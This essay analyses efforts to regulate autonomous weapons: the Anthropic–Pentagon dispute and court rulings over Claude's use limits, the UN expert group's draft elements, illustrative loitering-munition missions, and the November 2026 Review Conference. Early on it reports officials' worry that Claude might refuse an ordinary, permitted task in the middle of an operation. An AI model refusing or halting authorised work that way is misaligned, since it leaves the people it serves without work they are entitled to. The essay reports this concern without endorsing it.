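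Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about error. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. This gives little support to the view that machines must never choose whom to kill. The company also had an interest in protecting its reputation for caution.

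The Pentagon argued that law and elected officials should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own. Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. That worry grew after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation that press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The argument about who sets the limits deserves to be taken seriously, because a company answers to its owners, and people who are glad that Anthropic refused to help with autonomous weapons might object if another company refused to help defend Taiwan. But firms often turn down government work, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

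The administration went much further. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. The formal determination, which he signed on 3 March, removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. NSPM-11 later made this approach general policy by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum.

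Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation before her was unlawful. She called it "arbitrary and capricious" and retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers technology that someone might "manipulate" to disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which is manipulation whatever the motive. He had "no reason to doubt" that its intentions were noble. The judges thought the two rulings could stand together because the law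 in the California case refers to an "adversary" and theirs to "any person".

On that reading, almost any supplier that builds a limit into its software could be a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also argued that Hegseth had announced the decision before finding reasons for it.

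The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

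Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. xAI agreed to all lawful uses, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April. OpenAI announced its own within hours of the break with Anthropic and said it kept the same limits. The part it published forbids using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each strike, that clause forbids much less than it seems to. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing. That would protect against a weaker directive later but wouldn't make the 2023 version stricter.

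Congress could set a firmer limit. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would stop autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, and one from Senator Adam Schiff would give a named commander ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled weapons. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes both. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). His route is more promising because Congress passes that bill every year. If a law like Slotkin's took effect, a contract for all lawful uses would no longer cover strikes that no human had authorised, and a supplier would not have to forbid them itself.

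## What a rule on human judgement would require, and what states have agreed

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a set of elements for an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this a "monumental result" the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, and the experts' mandate required them not to prejudge which it would be.

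The elements turn human judgement and control into duties for officers, engineers and governments. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, sets out these duties in detail. UNODA (2026) lists three later versions that preceded the final report, the last dated the day before adoption. The December wording therefore shows how such duties could work in practice, but not exactly what states adopted.

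### A definition based on capability

In December the experts described an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The September version uses the words "is capable of". A few hours before the group adopted that version, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding that these words refer to what a system is able to do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group did not adopt proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function.

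The difference matters for a drone that a pilot normally steers, but whose software can find its own target if the radio link fails. If the definition depended on purpose, the manufacturer could call it a piloted drone with a backup mode. Under a capability test, it counts as an autonomous weapon, and so does a ship's gun that the crew usually aims by hand. This makes the definition very broad, but the breadth does little harm as long as most of the rules limit how armies use these weapons instead of banning them.

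In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon picks from it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This implies that munitions sent against a tank column a scout has just found may fall outside the definition, while munitions sent to look for tanks fall inside it. Armies will probably argue about how long a group stays specific, since a column seen at dawn may have broken up by noon.

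### What the December draft would forbid

The December draft would prohibit armies from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It would also prohibit them from directing autonomous weapons at civilians, or using the weapons when nobody could anticipate an attack's effects and keep those effects within the limits that IHL sets for the situation.

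The rules on indiscriminate weapons and on attacking civilians already apply to every weapon. The rule on anticipating and limiting effects adds more, because it turns a general duty into a check that a commander has to make before each launch. A weapon might meet this rule at sea but not in a town. The ICRC treated the rule as essential when it commented on the July version.

### Two missions with 40 munitions

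During the September session, a UN research institute ran four morning workshops in which delegates worked through realistic combat scenarios. Two invented missions can serve as similar scenarios here.

A commander has 40 loitering munitions. In the vehicle hunt, they may attack any vehicle within 400 square kilometres for six hours. In the radar strike, they may attack radars within four square kilometres for 20 minutes, with at most four strikes. Both missions fall under the definition because the munitions choose their own targets from a class. The table compares the two missions with the practical limits in the December draft.

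| Limit in the December draft | Vehicle hunt | Radar strike |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Fails almost everywhere | Passes if the target profile excludes civilian radars |
| Defined perimeter | Has one, of 400 km² | Has one, of 4 km² |
| Limited duration | Six hours, with no maximum in the draft | 20 minutes |
| Limited number of engagements | No limit set, so up to 40 | Four |
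| Effects that people can anticipate and control | Very doubtful | Probably |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Depends on the munition | Depends on the munition |

The vehicle hunt is unlawful mainly because it targets "any vehicle". Suppose the area contains 100 military vehicles and 800 civilian ones. Munitions that strike whatever vehicle they meet would hit about 36 civilian vehicles and four military ones. The December draft would prohibit this, but existing law already does, and the plan would be just as unlawful with piloted drones. It would still be unlawful if the civilians were evacuated, because military ambulances are also vehicles and the Geneva Conventions protect them.

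The answer is less clear if the commander changes the target to tanks. Suppose all 100 military vehicles are tanks, and the software recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles, or eight, for tanks. About three of the 40 munitions would then hit civilian vehicles. A court might well accept the loss of three civilian vehicles to destroy 37 tanks. But the commander must also take feasible precautions, and perhaps he could have halved the area or waited for better pictures. Under the December draft, states were to limit area, duration and the number of strikes, but the draft contained no figures. It therefore does not settle whether this mission would be allowed, though it is the kind armies are most likely to want.

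Area and duration matter because the facts can change while the munitions search. Multiplying the two gives 2,400 square-kilometre-hours for the vehicle hunt and about 1.3 for the radar strike. If civilian cars enter at the same rate per square kilometre in both places, about 1,800 times as many will arrive after the commander's assessment in the vehicle hunt as in the radar strike. The larger area also makes the assessment harder. An analyst who needs ten minutes to study recent pictures of each square kilometre could cover the radar area in 40 minutes, but would need almost 67 hours for the vehicle hunt.

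The radar strike comes close to meeting all the limits. The profile would have to exclude radars used by airports and weather services, and the analyst would still have to check what is beside each military radar.

The cap of four strikes is difficult to build because the enemy may jam the munitions' radios. The commander might send 40 munitions because he expects the enemy to shoot most of them down. If they keep a shared count of strikes by radio and the enemy jams it, a fifth and a sixth might strike as well. A safer design would give four munitions one electronic permission each to strike, which they could pass on by radio but not copy. Jamming could then reduce the number of strikes but not raise it above four.

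### Stopping, testing and answering for the weapon

The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. If a weapon needs both features, an officer who learns after an hour that refugees have reached the area can call off the vehicle hunt. If it needs only one, munitions that nobody can contact are acceptable as long as they destroy themselves after six hours, and they could keep attacking for five hours after the officer learns about the refugees. The Holy See's requirement that people keep control even when communications are degraded is much stricter.

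Another measure would prevent the software from significantly changing the mission without a person's involvement, including through machine learning during the flight. For example, munitions that found no radars in their four square kilometres could not extend the search to the next valley on their own.

States should also test the weapons, including in realistic simulations of the places where they will use them. According to the ICRC, the July version also covered "variable" environments and required the functions that find and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, but "adequately" is vague. To be 95% confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 100, engineers need about 300 tests in a row without an error, because a weapon with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. A weapon that passed in open country in summer would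 need further tests in snow or in towns.

The rules on responsibility in the December draft were fairly thorough. A responsible chain of human command had to direct the weapons, and states had to be able to investigate possible violations. Operators were to get training, and displays they could understand. After a failed radar strike, an inquiry should be able to name the officer who chose the area and the one who approved the target profile. But an army would mostly be investigating itself, and other states would find its conclusions hard to verify.

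### What delegates removed

Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted the corresponding paragraph from the version of 3 September. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He suggested the subject might return in future negotiations.

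Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia complained that the new version did not address transfers or the risk of weapons reaching the wrong hands. Their concern seems justified, because without such a paragraph the duties fall mainly on the state that launches the munitions and hardly affect a state that sells them to a reckless government.

By July, the draft already no longer required targets to be military "by nature", as a tank, a warship or a military radar is. A bridge may become a military objective because of its location, and a bus because soldiers are riding in it. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, since a bus may be carrying civilians again by the time a munition finds it. It cites the December draft as containing this restriction, although that draft used the looser term "military objects".

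The restriction would limit the vehicle hunt to tanks and similar vehicles and leave the radar strike unchanged. A drawback is that autonomous drones could not attack the motorcycles and ordinary cars that Russian troops in Ukraine often use in assaults, even though these are lawful targets while soldiers use them. Piloted drones could still attack these vehicles, unless jamming had grounded the drones.

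Two more changes came to light after the September session, though the evidence for one is thin. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute, without naming them. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) cites an earlier report that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft required a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but it did not require a check on individual targets. Either delegates added a stricter check in 2026 and then removed it, or the report overstates what they removed.

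### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC also asked for a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which neither the December nor the July draft contained. Its proposed clause would cover weapons that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. When In den Bosch listed his main changes to the text on 3 September, he mentioned neither this ban nor the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

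The proposal's language comes from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which likewise does not ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles. The clause would therefore not affect either of the commander's missions, although his munitions would kill tank crews and radar technicians. It would forbid him to send the same 40 munitions after armed men on foot, even if he limited the attack to four square kilometres and 20 minutes. Without the clause, he would only have to show that he could anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires.

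This has the odd result that an autonomous munition could destroy an armoured carrier with ten soldiers inside but could not attack one machine-gunner. That is hard to defend if the objection is that machines should never kill people. It makes more sense as a way of preventing mistakes, because an armoured carrier looks much the same all day, while a soldier can surrender in a second and a farmer can look like a soldier.

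Armies would lose a useful weapon, because infantry in Ukraine often advance on foot in twos and threes, where jamming may stop piloted drones. But these are also the weapons that would be most useful to death squads. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that criminal organisations and armed groups would find them increasingly easy to obtain unless states prohibited them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

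### Türkiye's understanding of the text

On the last day of the September session, Türkiye told the group its terms for joining the consensus. It said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on the record.

Türkiye also said that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, so on this reading the text gives it no new duty to review the munitions in either mission. Türkiye said the definition is only descriptive, and that weapons may carry out functions by themselves within limits a person has authorised. It would not accept the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty or as a reason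 to share source code or training data.

Much of this is legally correct. France and Portugal also reminded the group that it was not writing a treaty, and no version of the text would have required a person to control a weapon at every moment. The important claim is that "human judgement and control" adds nothing to IHL. If that is true, a commander who has complied with IHL has automatically exercised enough judgement, and nobody could object to the tank version of the vehicle hunt just because it ran for six hours. Supporters of a treaty want the phrase to become a separate duty.

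The ICRC partly agrees with Türkiye about the text, since it asked for its two additions in part so that the elements would do more than "merely restate the provisions of IHL". Türkiye's understanding doesn't bind the other 127 parties, but it weakens any claim that all parties accepted a new standard in September.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They included 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the total. Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed that the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, should start those negotiations and aim to finish within a year. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons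 and regulate others.

Russia led the opposition. At a preparatory meeting in September, it had said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. But it wanted the experts' meetings to continue as a "forum for discussions" and called talks anywhere else counterproductive. This strategy makes sense for a state that doesn't want a treaty, because it can block one in the CCW.

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue in an informal format. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was not acting in good faith, whereas the Americans were looking for a statement everyone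 could accept, according to the summary in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Anonymous diplomats have their own reasons for blaming Russia, but its reported procedural objections are consistent with what they said.

The United States did not want a binding commitment either, and suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on treaties in 15 months. France tried to build support for a mixture of binding rules and voluntary measures.

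The reported positions of the other states are hard to reconcile. The Guardian lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states, along with China, Iran and Ukraine, supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The overlap may be because a government could prefer a non-binding agreement and still accept a protocol if others insisted. Over 100 states asked for new law.

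The conference reached a compromise that gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding (A News). The conference president said that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

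### What "elaborate" leaves undecided

The verb in a mandate matters less than the kind of document it names. The mandate on autonomous weapons names only an instrument, so the experts could fulfil it with a code of conduct. By contrast, the committee on cybercrime that the UN General Assembly set up in 2019, on a proposal Russia itself had sponsored, had a mandate to "elaborate" a convention, and five years later its work became a binding treaty.

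An open mandate can still produce binding law. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. But that subject was much easier, because clearing them up after a war does not require an army to give up any weapon.

The mandate also settles none of the disputes over the content. The experts could restore the restriction to objects military by nature, add the ban on targeting people and set numerical limits on area and duration, or they could weaken what they agreed in September. Any of the 128 parties can block any of these changes, so the text is unlikely to gain hard limits before 2028 unless Russia or the United States changes its position. A softer text that both could sign seems more likely, and it might still be useful if it kept the December draft's list of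 things a commander has to limit.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In May 1996, CCW states tightened the restrictions on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban. They agreed the text within a year, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. In November 2006, states at a CCW review conference could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway gathered willing governments in Oslo three months later, and they agreed a ban in Dublin in May 2008, after 15 months of talks, the period Docherty mentioned.

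States could also adopt a treaty in the UN General Assembly, which can do so by vote, without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to 3. The 163 states that supported the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons in committee would be more than enough to adopt a treaty, although many of them might not vote for one with strict limits.

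A treaty made this way can influence states that never join. The United States stayed out of the mine ban, but it had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and did not resume for three decades. It then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, when it judged that Ukraine needed them. Russia, which joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions treaty, has used both weapons throughout the war.

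The recent withdrawals are the strongest evidence against this route. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that they were part of the background to the experts' talks in March. The five countries that decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban all border Russia. One of them, Lithuania, had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

Still, about 160 states remain in the mine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. If a state withdraws during an armed conflict, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. States writing rules on autonomous weapons could copy the withdrawal clause, though it might deter countries that fear an invasion from joining.

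Autonomous weapons are also less suited to this approach than mines were. Many armies could do without anti-personnel mines, but most want a way to keep drones working through jamming. A ban on software would be harder to verify than a ban on mines. The main military powers would probably stay out, as China, Russia and the United States did with both earlier bans. Limits on how large an area a munition may search would not protect people from armies that had not accepted those limits.

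The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks like a better candidate. It would forbid a recognisable kind of weapon that few armies depend on yet, and states could join without giving up missile defence or anti-tank munitions. An early ban might discourage companies from developing these weapons and help governments stop sales to police forces and armed groups, but it would do little to stop Russia from using them in Ukraine.

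States could negotiate that ban elsewhere while the experts keep meeting in Geneva, but the cluster munitions talks show how one process can obstruct the other. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have immediately banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states rejected it, partly because they thought it would make the remaining weapons look legitimate. Their own ban stayed intact, but the countries with the largest stocks accepted no new limits.
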